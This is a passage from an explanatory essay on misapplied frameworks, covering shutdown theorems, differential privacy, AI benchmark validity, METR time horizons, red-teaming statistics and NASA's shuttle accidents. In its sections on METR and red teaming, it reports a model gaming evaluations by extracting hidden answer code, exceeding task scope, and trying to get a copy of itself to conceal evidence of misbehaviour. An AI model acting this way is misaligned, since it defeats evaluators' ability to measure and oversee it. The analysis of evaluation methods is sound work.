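If q is 0.9, this is 7.5% with three rooms and about 10% with a thousand. The theorem justifies the fraction n/(n + 1), which is close to 1 in any environment with many outcomes, so the result depends almost entirely on q. The theorem contains no information about q. The assumption that failures are random is also doubtful, because designers who narrowly miss their target may still produce something close to it.

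In his 2026 paper, Thorstad turns to the informal arguments for expecting designers to fail badly. He accepts that training often produces goals its designers didn't intend. For example, one agent, rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. But an AI system that cared a little too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned by some definitions without threatening anyone. Thorstad argues that no known example comes close to the degree of misalignment that these arguments require.

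Thorstad is right that the degree needs its own argument, but some of his evidence against it is thin. Russell imagined a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, whether it would do this, and the answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognize the plan as wrong, but one conversation is too little evidence to infer how a more capable system would behave while carrying out a long task.

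The theorems are therefore a legitimate reason to pay attention to shutdown when designing an AI system, but they don't prove that AI will resist shutdown. Someone who claims that mathematicians have proved this, then defends only the result about the number of reward functions when challenged, is making a motte-and-bailey argument.

### Differential privacy when ε is large

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about what an analysis of personal data can reveal. It can mislead even where its assumptions hold, because its strength depends on a number that people sometimes don't consider when they mention the guarantee.

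Suppose a procedure K takes a database and returns an answer with some random noise added. K is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr(K(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(K(D₂) ∈ S).

Under ε-differential privacy, if each record belongs to a different person, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. This limit is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 2,981 when ε is 8.

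*A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues, 2022) explains these values with an old survey technique called randomized response. Suppose an app asks people whether they have a certain disease and sometimes reports the opposite of what they answer. The app is ε-differentially private if it reports the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73.1% when ε is 1. If 100 out of 10,000 people have the disease, the app reports "yes" for about 73 of them and for about 2,660 of the others. A person reported as a "yes" therefore has only a 2.7% chance of having the disease, compared with 1% before the report. The table repeats the calculation for other values of ε.

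| ε | Factor e^ε | Chance that the app reports the true answer | Chance that a person with a reported "yes" has the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 55 | 98.2% | 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

An app with ε = 8 meets the definition of differential privacy but guarantees its users almost no protection. Cynthia Dwork, who introduced differential privacy, recommended values such as 0.01 or 0.1, or sometimes the natural logarithm of 2 or 3, which let one person's data change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2 or 3. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues found that widely cited machine-learning papers often used 8 or more. They also cite reports from 2014 and 2017 that Google had used values up to 9 and Apple values between 6 and 43, though both companies may have changed their practice since.

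Researchers choose large values of ε because smaller values require more noise, which makes models less accurate. In a 2016 study that Blanco-Justicia and colleagues include, a program that classified small photographs was 86% accurate without privacy protection, 73% with ε = 8, 70% with ε = 4 and 67% with ε = 2.

A small ε can mislead people who forget what it applies to. When several releases use the same person's data, their values of ε add up. If the app sends a new report with ε = 1 every day, the total after eight days is 8, and the relevant guarantee is the one in the last row of the table. According to the review, Apple avoided this addition by treating one person's data from different days as independent, although someone who has a disease on Monday will usually have it on Tuesday. Similarly, when one person contributes many records, such as daily readings from a fitness tracker,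 a guarantee that protects each reading doesn't necessarily protect the person.

Most work in machine learning uses a weaker definition, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. The usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of records. One study in the review used a δ of 0.001 with a database of 48,842 people, where 1/n is about 0.00002. With that δ, a system could publish each person's complete record with a probability of one in a thousand and still satisfy the weaker definition, even with ε = 0. It would expose about 49 people in this database.

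A large ε doesn't prove that a system leaks data, because e^ε is only an upper limit. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues tested leakage in practice by trying to identify which records had been in a model's training data. They measured the attacker's advantage, which is the share of training records correctly identified minus the share of other records wrongly identified as training data. The advantage was 0.642 for an unprotected model that classified the same kind of photographs. Training with differential privacy reduced it considerably at every ε they tried, including values far above 8, but made the model less accurate. Two ordinary techniques for limiting memorization of training data reduced the advantage to 0.099 and raised accuracy from 67% to 72%.

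They conclude that with such large values of ε, differential privacy does little more than add noise, and that developers should test the result. They are somewhat too dismissive of values just above 1. They rely on a proof that the attacker's advantage can't exceed e^ε − 1, but that limit is uninformative once ε is above 0.69, because the advantage can never exceed 1. Applying the definition of differential privacy to both of the attacker's possible answers, "present" and "absent", gives a tighter limit of (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). This limit is 0.46 when ε is 1, which is real protection, but 0.999 when ε is 8.

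Their experiments are also limited in scope. Even if one attack fails, a better one might succeed against the model with an advantage of 0.099. Differential privacy with a small ε limits every possible attack, including those nobody has invented yet. A developer who uses ε = 8 can truthfully report that the noise stopped the attacks in a test, but has given up almost all of the protection against future attacks, which is why people want a mathematical guarantee.

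## Test scores taken as proof of safety

No theorem covers everything a general-purpose AI model might do, so developers who call a model safe mostly rely on tests. Someone then has to infer from the scores how the model will behave elsewhere. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) divide this inference into steps. A measurement assigns a value, such as 15 out of 20 problems solved from the International Mathematical Olympiad. An evaluation interprets that value, perhaps as proficiency in competition algebra. A claim is what someone then asserts about the system, such as that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

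Accuracy on the questions in an algebra textbook is called a criterion, which testers can measure directly. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, an abstract property that testers have to infer from such measurements. Safety is also a construct, while the refusal rate of the hypothetical chatbot in the earlier example is a criterion. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property people say it measures.

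### From a score to a property

The evidence a claim needs depends on how far the claim goes beyond what was measured. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on medical questions. If the developer claims only that it answers such questions accurately, the test has to cover the relevant cases and resemble the intended setting. A claim that the chatbot would pass a nursing exam also needs evidence that scores on the test predict scores on the exam. A claim that it is trustworthy needs an account of what trustworthiness is and how it shows in behaviour.

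Salaudeen and colleagues use five kinds of validity from psychology to check such claims. The examples in the table use an invented test that counts harmful answers to medical questions.

| Validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all relevant cases? | Does it include doses for children? |
| Criterion | Do the scores agree with a trusted standard, or predict one? | Do doctors find fewer dangerous answers from models that score well? |
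| Construct | Does the test measure the intended property? | Does a model score well by giving good advice, or by refusing to answer? |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Does it hold when worried parents write the questions? |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the score? | Will a clinic stop checking the answers? |

The same test can be valid for one claim but not for another. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

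Their main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs get only 65% right. In *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a Stanford policy brief based on the paper, Salaudeen and three co-authors judge that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer questions of this kind. They think the claim that it can answer graduate-level questions across the sciences needs more evidence, because GPQA leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. They consider the claim that it has general graduate-level reasoning largely unsupported.

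The brief says that GPQA results have been shown to generalize to other graduate-level assessments, but the paper says this remains unverified because nobody had compared GPQA with other multiple-choice science tests. A policymaker who reads only the brief will therefore think that GPQA has passed a check that had not yet been done.

Salaudeen and colleagues want claims about constructs to be supported by a "nomological network", a map of how a construct relates to other constructs and to things testers can observe. Psychologists have drawn such maps for human intelligence. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an explicit one for AI, so their method is better at narrowing a broad claim than at establishing it. Narrowing is still useful, since a benchmark that provides little evidence about reasoning may provide good evidence about performance on exam questions. Narrowing claims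 also matters for regulation, because the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk and so carry extra obligations.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes one of the most widely shared graphs in the field. It shows how the "time horizon" of AI models has grown. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR estimates it in three steps:

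1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses estimates.
2. An AI agent, which is a model connected to software tools, attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the probability of success at each task length.

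With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the best fit for some agent is h = 2 hours and b = 1. The curve then predicts success in 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The agent's 80% time horizon is half an hour.

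Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, results on long tasks affect the estimate for short ones. Suppose the agent gets better at eight-hour tasks and the best fit becomes h = 2.5 hours and b = 0.75. The predicted success rate on eight-hour tasks rises from 20% to about 29%, but the 80% time horizon drops from 30 minutes to about 24. In a January 2026 note for METR (2026), a lead author on the original time horizon paper warns about this effect and says many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

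In that note and on its website, METR has answered the common misreadings. The table applies them to a model with a time horizon of eight hours.

| Misreading | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| The model can work unattended for eight hours. | The hours are a person's. Agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. |
| It can do half of all intellectual work that takes eight hours. | The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. |
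| It has an even chance on every eight-hour task. | On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. |
| People can hand over any task shorter than eight hours. | Some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more. |
| It can replace an employee for a day. | Eight hours is what someone new to the project would need, and most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. |
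| Doubling the horizon would double the amount of automation. | The remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix. |

These misreadings are common outside METR. According to the journalist Derek Thompson, Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told *MIT Technology Review* that people were reading too much into the graph in "a bunch of ways". The business blog Enterprise DNA describes the horizon as "how long the model can independently complete complex tasks". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) correctly explains that the horizon is not continuous runtime. Even specialists can be imprecise. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* bases the figure on "the longest task that the model can complete", but the agent in the example above, which has a two-hour horizon, completes a fifth of eight-hour tasks.

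The estimates are also imprecise. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post, only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's February progress report already described the larger collection as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved almost all of it. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Since May, METR has warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

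The January note treats the trend as more important than any single model's horizon, because an error of a factor of two makes little difference to a trend that covers several orders of magnitude. It maintains that the long-run doubling time is six to seven months. Horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months before the note, doubling about every three and a half months, so a forecast depends heavily on which period one extrapolates. The note adds that most of the longer tasks have no measured human completion times, which could distort the apparent acceleration.

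### When cheating changes the score

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how much a score can depend on the definition of success. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

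| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

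The three treatments of cheating measure different things. If cheating counts as failure, the score measures how often the model solves a task within the rules, so a model that cheats gets no credit even if it could have solved the task honestly. If cheating counts as success, the score measures how often the model satisfies the scoring program. A manager who wants to delegate work needs the first score, while someone worried about what a model could do by ignoring rules might care more about the second. Neither score separates how capable the model is from how willing it is to cheat.

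METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may be right, but citing the 11.3-hour figure as proof would misrepresent METR's argument.

A short time horizon can support the claim that a model can't yet carry out long technical projects by itself, which is one part of a case for safety. It can't show that the model would behave well if it could carry them out. METR focused on Sol's capabilities rather than its alignment because it thinks capability is what currently limits the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. In its summary for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) stated that it had not assessed whether the model had particular alignment properties or whether Anthropic had complied with the thresholds in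 its own policies.

### From test tasks to real work

Records of real work offer a check on external validity. OpenAI reported in late 2026 that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing code that runs models for users. By contrast, even the lowest estimate for Sol on METR's test implies success at more than half of six-hour tasks.

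Naam argues from data of this kind in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart, and forecasts built on it, badly overstate what AI can do in real research. This is a strong objection to treating the horizon as a measure of general research ability. It doesn't refute the measurement, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR had found that agents do worse on messier work. The two sets of figures are also hard to compare directly because, as OpenAI cautions, its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved.

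METR has since tried to narrow the gap with an update published in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, the update includes longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can therefore have a long time horizon on tasks that a program can mark and still do poorly on tasks that require judgement.

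### ARC-AGI-3 and the claim of general intelligence

A developer can also get two very different scores for the same model by changing the software around it. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark measures how efficiently a system learns new skills in unfamiliar puzzle environments where it has to work out what to do. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published a headline score of 99.9% on the benchmark.

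Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) but only 62.7% with another. The first was a "Provider Adapter" harness that rival developers couldn't use, and the second was the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer. Both measurements are legitimate, but comparisons with a competitor's model need the 62.7%, since the 99.9% shows what Astra can do with OpenAI's best supporting software.

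OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a much broader claim at the launch, suggesting that people might look back and decide that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived at about this time, and that "it might be about this model". Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, said that Astra represented meaningful progress but "we are not claiming that it is AGI". His statement is a non-claim, meaning that it names a conclusion that the people who produced the result don't draw. The foundation had said from the start that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, because its puzzles, unlike the real world, are closed and deterministic.

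This non-claim is convincing because it came from people with good reason to praise the result. Kamradt also called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested, and the foundation's testers found that Astra needed on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did. Evidence from other tests was mixed. Live Science reports that Astra did no better than its predecessor on an index by the company Artificial Analysis that combines several tests of general reasoning. If two tests are supposed to measure the same construct, a large gain on one and none on the other is reason to suspect that at least one of them does not measure it.

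A draft for journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but OpenAI published 99.9%. Anka Reuel, a co-author of *Measurement to Meaning*, and Mike Hardy blamed such changes in OpenAI's figures on "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests with slightly different instructions, software or computing power in search of the highest score. The difference between the two scores is small, but a score selected from many attempts shows the best a system has done, and a buyer usually wants to know how it will perform in ordinary use. Neither score is evidence about safety, since no puzzle in the benchmark tests whether a model would harm anyone.

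### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Benchmarks designed to test safety have a different weakness, because a model may score better on them simply by being more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues investigated this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined these into a single capability score for each model using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. They then compared the models' rankings on capability with their rankings on each safety benchmark.

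The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's correlation. If no models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and, in the same order, 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 on a truthfulness test. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If the same models rank 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 on resistance to manipulation, the squared differences add up to 26 and ρ = −0.3. A developer who releases a more capable model can expect a better truthfulness score without doing any work on truthfulness, but can't expect the same for resistance to manipulation.

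Ren and colleagues found that general capability correlated strongly with scores on several established safety benchmarks. These included TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests whether it can predict common moral judgements. The correlation was much weaker for some tests of bias and resistance to manipulation. On WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help people make weapons, more capable models looked less safe. Ren and colleagues concluded that developers could pass off general progress as safety progress, and that safety researchers should prefer benchmarks on which capability alone doesn't raise the score.

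A safety benchmark that merely tracks capability lacks what *Measurement to Meaning* calls discriminant validity, the ability to tell apart constructs that should be distinct. But a high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark fails to measure safety. If more capable models give fewer dangerous answers to medical questions, patients are safer, whatever caused the improvement. The correlation is better evidence about the cause, because it suggests that the improvement would have come without any safety research. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, since one that assigned scores at random would measure nothing and still have a correlation near zero.

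The correlations also describe the models of 2024. Developers can change these correlations by training models on a particular safety problem, so the study is a better guide to method than to current models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the wider set of checks. It uses the framework of Salaudeen and colleagues to examine tests for properties such as situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. It considers whether a test agrees with other measures of the same property, distinguishes that property from others, and covers all of its relevant aspects.

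Problems can arise before anyone runs a test. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) distinguish four levels: the background concept (a loose everyday idea), the systematized concept (an explicit definition), the instrument that measures it, and the resulting measurements. They think AI researchers tend to go straight from the loose idea to the instrument.

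"Hallucination", or stating false things as fact, shows why the missing definition matters. Live Science reports that Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% on OpenAI's internal tests, down from 12.2% for Sol. Artificial Analysis also found an improvement, but its figures were 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol. Different questions or a different definition could explain the gap. Suppose a model gets 92 of 100 questions right, gives 4 wrong answers and admits 4 times that it doesn't know. Its hallucination rate is 4% of all questions, but 50% of those it couldn't answer correctly. A hospital told only that the rate is 4% can't tell which rate the developer measured.

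### When attackers find nothing

When AI developers red-team a model, a successful attack proves that the model can fail in that way, but a series of failed attacks is harder to interpret. Suppose testers make 500 attacks on a chatbot and all of them fail. If each attack independently had a probability p of succeeding, the probability of 500 failures would be (1 − p)^500. This drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.6%, so the testers can be 95% confident that the success rate is lower than that.

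That limit offers little protection against a determined attacker. With a success rate of 0.6%, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 45% chance of getting through at least once. The calculation also assumes that future attacks resemble the ones in the test. Like the experiments on differential privacy, it can't rule out a better attack.

For *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues surveyed research papers and industry cases. They found that exercises called red teaming differed in their purpose, in what the testers attacked, in the testers' methods and resources, and in what happened to the findings. They consider red teaming valuable, but think that presenting it as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater". They propose a list of questions for organizers to answer before and after an exercise. The survey shows that the statement "we red-teamed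 the model" contains too little information for an outsider to judge the exercise, but not that red teaming finds few problems.

Attack success rates from different tests are hard to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that using the same procedure on two systems is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid measurement. For example, attacks developed against one company's chatbot may fail against another's only because nobody adapted them. The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, testers who make one attempt per request will report a 1% success rate, while testers who make ten and count the request as a success if any of them works will report almost 10%.

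Some outside evaluators now publish the kind of detail that Feffer and colleagues wanted. In its report on Sol, which is mainly a test of capability, METR states which versions of the model OpenAI provided and that METR could read the model's unedited reasoning. It also discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR says that it did not change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

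OpenAI reported that Astra never exceeded the scope of its tasks in security evaluations, whereas Sol had done so in almost half of the test cases. If the tests were the same, this is a large improvement, though how much it shows about rare failures depends on the number of cases. The result also applies only to the model that OpenAI tested. Within weeks, the company abandoned the planned rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

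A clean result can also mean that a model has learned to hide its failures. METR saw Sol reasoning about the test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that these faults were so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse ones too. But METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks conventional testing before release can't establish whether such a model has improved or is hiding its faults, and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out.

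## Engineering and scientific frameworks used outside their range

People also use design rules, computer models, risk estimates and security certificates for cases they don't cover. Some of the best-documented examples come from older branches of engineering and science, where investigators or historians later examined the records. Their work often shows who knew about a limit and when.

### Challenger and the "safety factor of three"

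A safety factor is the ratio between the load a structure can bear and the greatest load its designers expect. If engineers expect at most 10 tonnes on a bridge and build it to carry 30 without cracking or bending permanently, its safety factor is three. The extra strength covers what they can't foresee, such as an overloaded lorry or a flaw in the steel.

NASA officials misused the term "safety factor" before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986 with seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal these joints, but on earlier flights the gas had eroded some of the rings or blown past them. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, describes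 how officials reasoned about the damage. On one flight, the erosion had reached a third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only after it was cut to a depth of one radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three".

Feynman asks readers to imagine a new bridge that cracks under its expected load. If a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor even though it is still standing, because the engineers designed it not to crack at all. The O-rings' designers hadn't allowed for any erosion either. The officials got their "three" by comparing the cut that made a ring fail with the damage on one flight. For a real safety factor, they would have had to compare what the ring could withstand with the conditions its designers expected, and the erosion showed that the actual conditions were different. Nobody understood those conditions well enough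 to rule out three times as much damage on the next flight.

NASA also had a formula for the erosion, which assumed that the depth varied as the heat raised to the power 0.58. The exponent came from fitting a line to data on a similar material. According to the formula, tripling the erosion would require about 6.6 times as much heat. But some of the data points lay at twice the fitted value, and if a ring eroded twice as much as the formula predicted, doubling the heat would be enough to triple the erosion (2^0.58 ≈ 1.5, and 1.5 × 2 = 3). The heat was also unpredictable, since it depended on holes that formed in the joint's putty.

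Feynman found that NASA had relaxed its standards for the shuttle's main engines too, although these worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. NASA seems to have started with a rule from civil aviation, under which a part may run for a given time only if two samples have each run twice as long without failure. Aviation regulators count a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. NASA set the limit for the blades of one fuel pump at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, which is when the earliest cracks had appeared. The aviation rule would have required replacing them after about 690 seconds.

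Officials defended this limit of 1,900 seconds as conservative because one turbine had run for twice that long, 3,800 seconds, without cracks. Two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Officials also argued that a blade had failed only if it broke completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman accepted that cracks might always grow slowly enough for a mission to end safely. But limiting use to half the time before the first crack is a different standard from limiting it to half the time before a blade breaks, and NASA hadn't shown that it met the second standard either.

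NASA officials repeatedly cited earlier flights that had landed safely with the same faults. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Management put the probability of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. If management were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

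### Columbia and the Crater model

Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle after engineers used a model far outside its tested range. NASA's design requirements prohibited the shuttle's external fuel tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle, but the tank shed insulating foam on most flights. In January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a large piece of foam struck the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers at Boeing, a NASA contractor, estimated the damage with a program called Crater while the shuttle was in orbit.

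Crater was based on an equation from 1966 for the impact of micrometeoroids, which engineers later adapted to the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. NASA mostly used it on launch days to decide whether ice falling from the tank would be dangerous. The predicted depth of the hole is

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V\*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6)).

Here L, d and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the debris, V is its speed perpendicular to the surface, and V\* is the speed at which it breaks the tile's coating. S_T and ρ_T are the strength and density of the tile. The formula gives an answer for debris of any size. Doubling both L and d doubles the predicted depth, but engineers had checked this only for small objects.

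| Property of the debris | Range in which Crater applied | Foam that hit Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | About 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

The foam's proportions, density and speed were within Crater's limits, but by the board's best estimate it was 400 times the size of the largest test object. The Boeing team's highest estimate was 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times the size of that object. Nobody had tested bigger debris because engineers hadn't believed any could hit the shuttle. The tests had also used single tiles instead of the groups installed on the wing.

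The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about applying it to such a large object. Boeing was moving this work from California to Houston, and he didn't consult the more experienced engineers in California. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes that in October 2002 the shuttle program had predicted the move would increase the risk to missions, because few of the experienced staff were willing to relocate.

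Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result for two reasons. Crater did not account for the lower layer of each tile, which is denser and much stronger than the rest. It had also predicted deeper holes in the tests than the debris actually made, so engineers regarded it as "conservative". The first reason is somewhat valid for debris of any size. The second is an overgeneralization, because the tests had shown Crater to be conservative only for small debris. The board concluded that Crater's precision is unknown outside its validated limits. Its prediction for a piece of foam 400 times larger could have been too high or too low.

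The wing's leading edge was made of another material, reinforced carbon-carbon. To assess it, the team used a similar formula that engineers had calibrated in 1984 by firing small pieces of ice. The formula predicted that debris would penetrate the edge if it struck at an angle of more than 15 degrees. In one of the team's scenarios, the foam hit the edge at 21 degrees. The engineers reasoned that foam is less dense than ice and concluded that it wouldn't penetrate at that angle, although some of them were uncomfortable with this extrapolation.

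Columbia and its crew of seven were lost on 1 February 2003. The board found that the foam had critically damaged the leading edge, according to findings reproduced by Spaceflight Now. Crater's prediction about the tiles therefore did not correctly forecast what destroyed the shuttle. But both calculations produced warnings, and the engineers overruled both with judgements they hadn't tested on large pieces of foam.

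The team knew it was using Crater outside its range and said so when it presented its analysis, but senior managers received the result without this caveat. More detailed simulation software existed, but Boeing and NASA hadn't approved it for this purpose because checking it against tests would have taken too long. The sensible response to Crater's result was to examine the wing, and the team did want images of it. But managers would consider a request for images only if there was a "mandatory need", which the team couldn't demonstrate without seeing the damage.

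Managers also argued from past flights, as they had before Challenger. They had justified an earlier launch by saying that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights. The foam that hit Columbia came from a fitting called the left bipod ramp. The board found that foam had come off there on six earlier flights, and that NASA hadn't noticed two of those losses at the time. The calculation for a run of failed attacks on a chatbot also applies here. After six safe landings, the 95% upper limit on the probability that losing foam from the ramp destroys the shuttle is 39%.

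### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, to estimate the risk of accidents at nuclear power plants. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes his project as the first probabilistic risk assessment, a method that calculates the probability of a large accident from the probabilities of many small failures. After three years of work by about 60 people, the commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400.

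Rasmussen's team drew event trees, which trace what can happen after an initial fault such as a broken pipe, and fault trees, which work backwards from a system's failure to its possible causes. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps and each has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 10,000 cases. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, such as a flooded room, both fail about once in 900 cases. Estimates of such common-cause failures can therefore matter more than precise data on individual pumps.

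The study put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one every 200 years on average across 100 reactors. The main report stated several limits. The team had analysed only two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, both water-cooled. They warned against extending the results beyond 100 reactors and about five years, though only because they expected newer plants to be safer. They couldn't fully cover sabotage because they had no convincing way to estimate its probability. They also left it to a broader part of society to decide whether the risk was acceptable.

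Most readers were more likely to see the executive summary, which compared reactors with other dangers. By its figures, an American's annual chance of dying in a reactor accident was 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for car accidents, and other human activities and natural events were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people. A footnote explained that the nuclear figures included only deaths soon after an accident. Later cancer deaths were in a separate table. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year, the study predicted fewer than 10 early deaths but 170 cancer deaths a year, or about 5,000 over three decades.

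The team made this choice because nobody had data on the long-term effects of fires or explosions to compare with the cancers. But the summary's most striking comparisons therefore left out most of the predicted deaths. In its press release, the regulator went further and claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce "fatal accidents" than other human activities. It did mention later health effects, which it described as a small percentage of the normal rate of illness.

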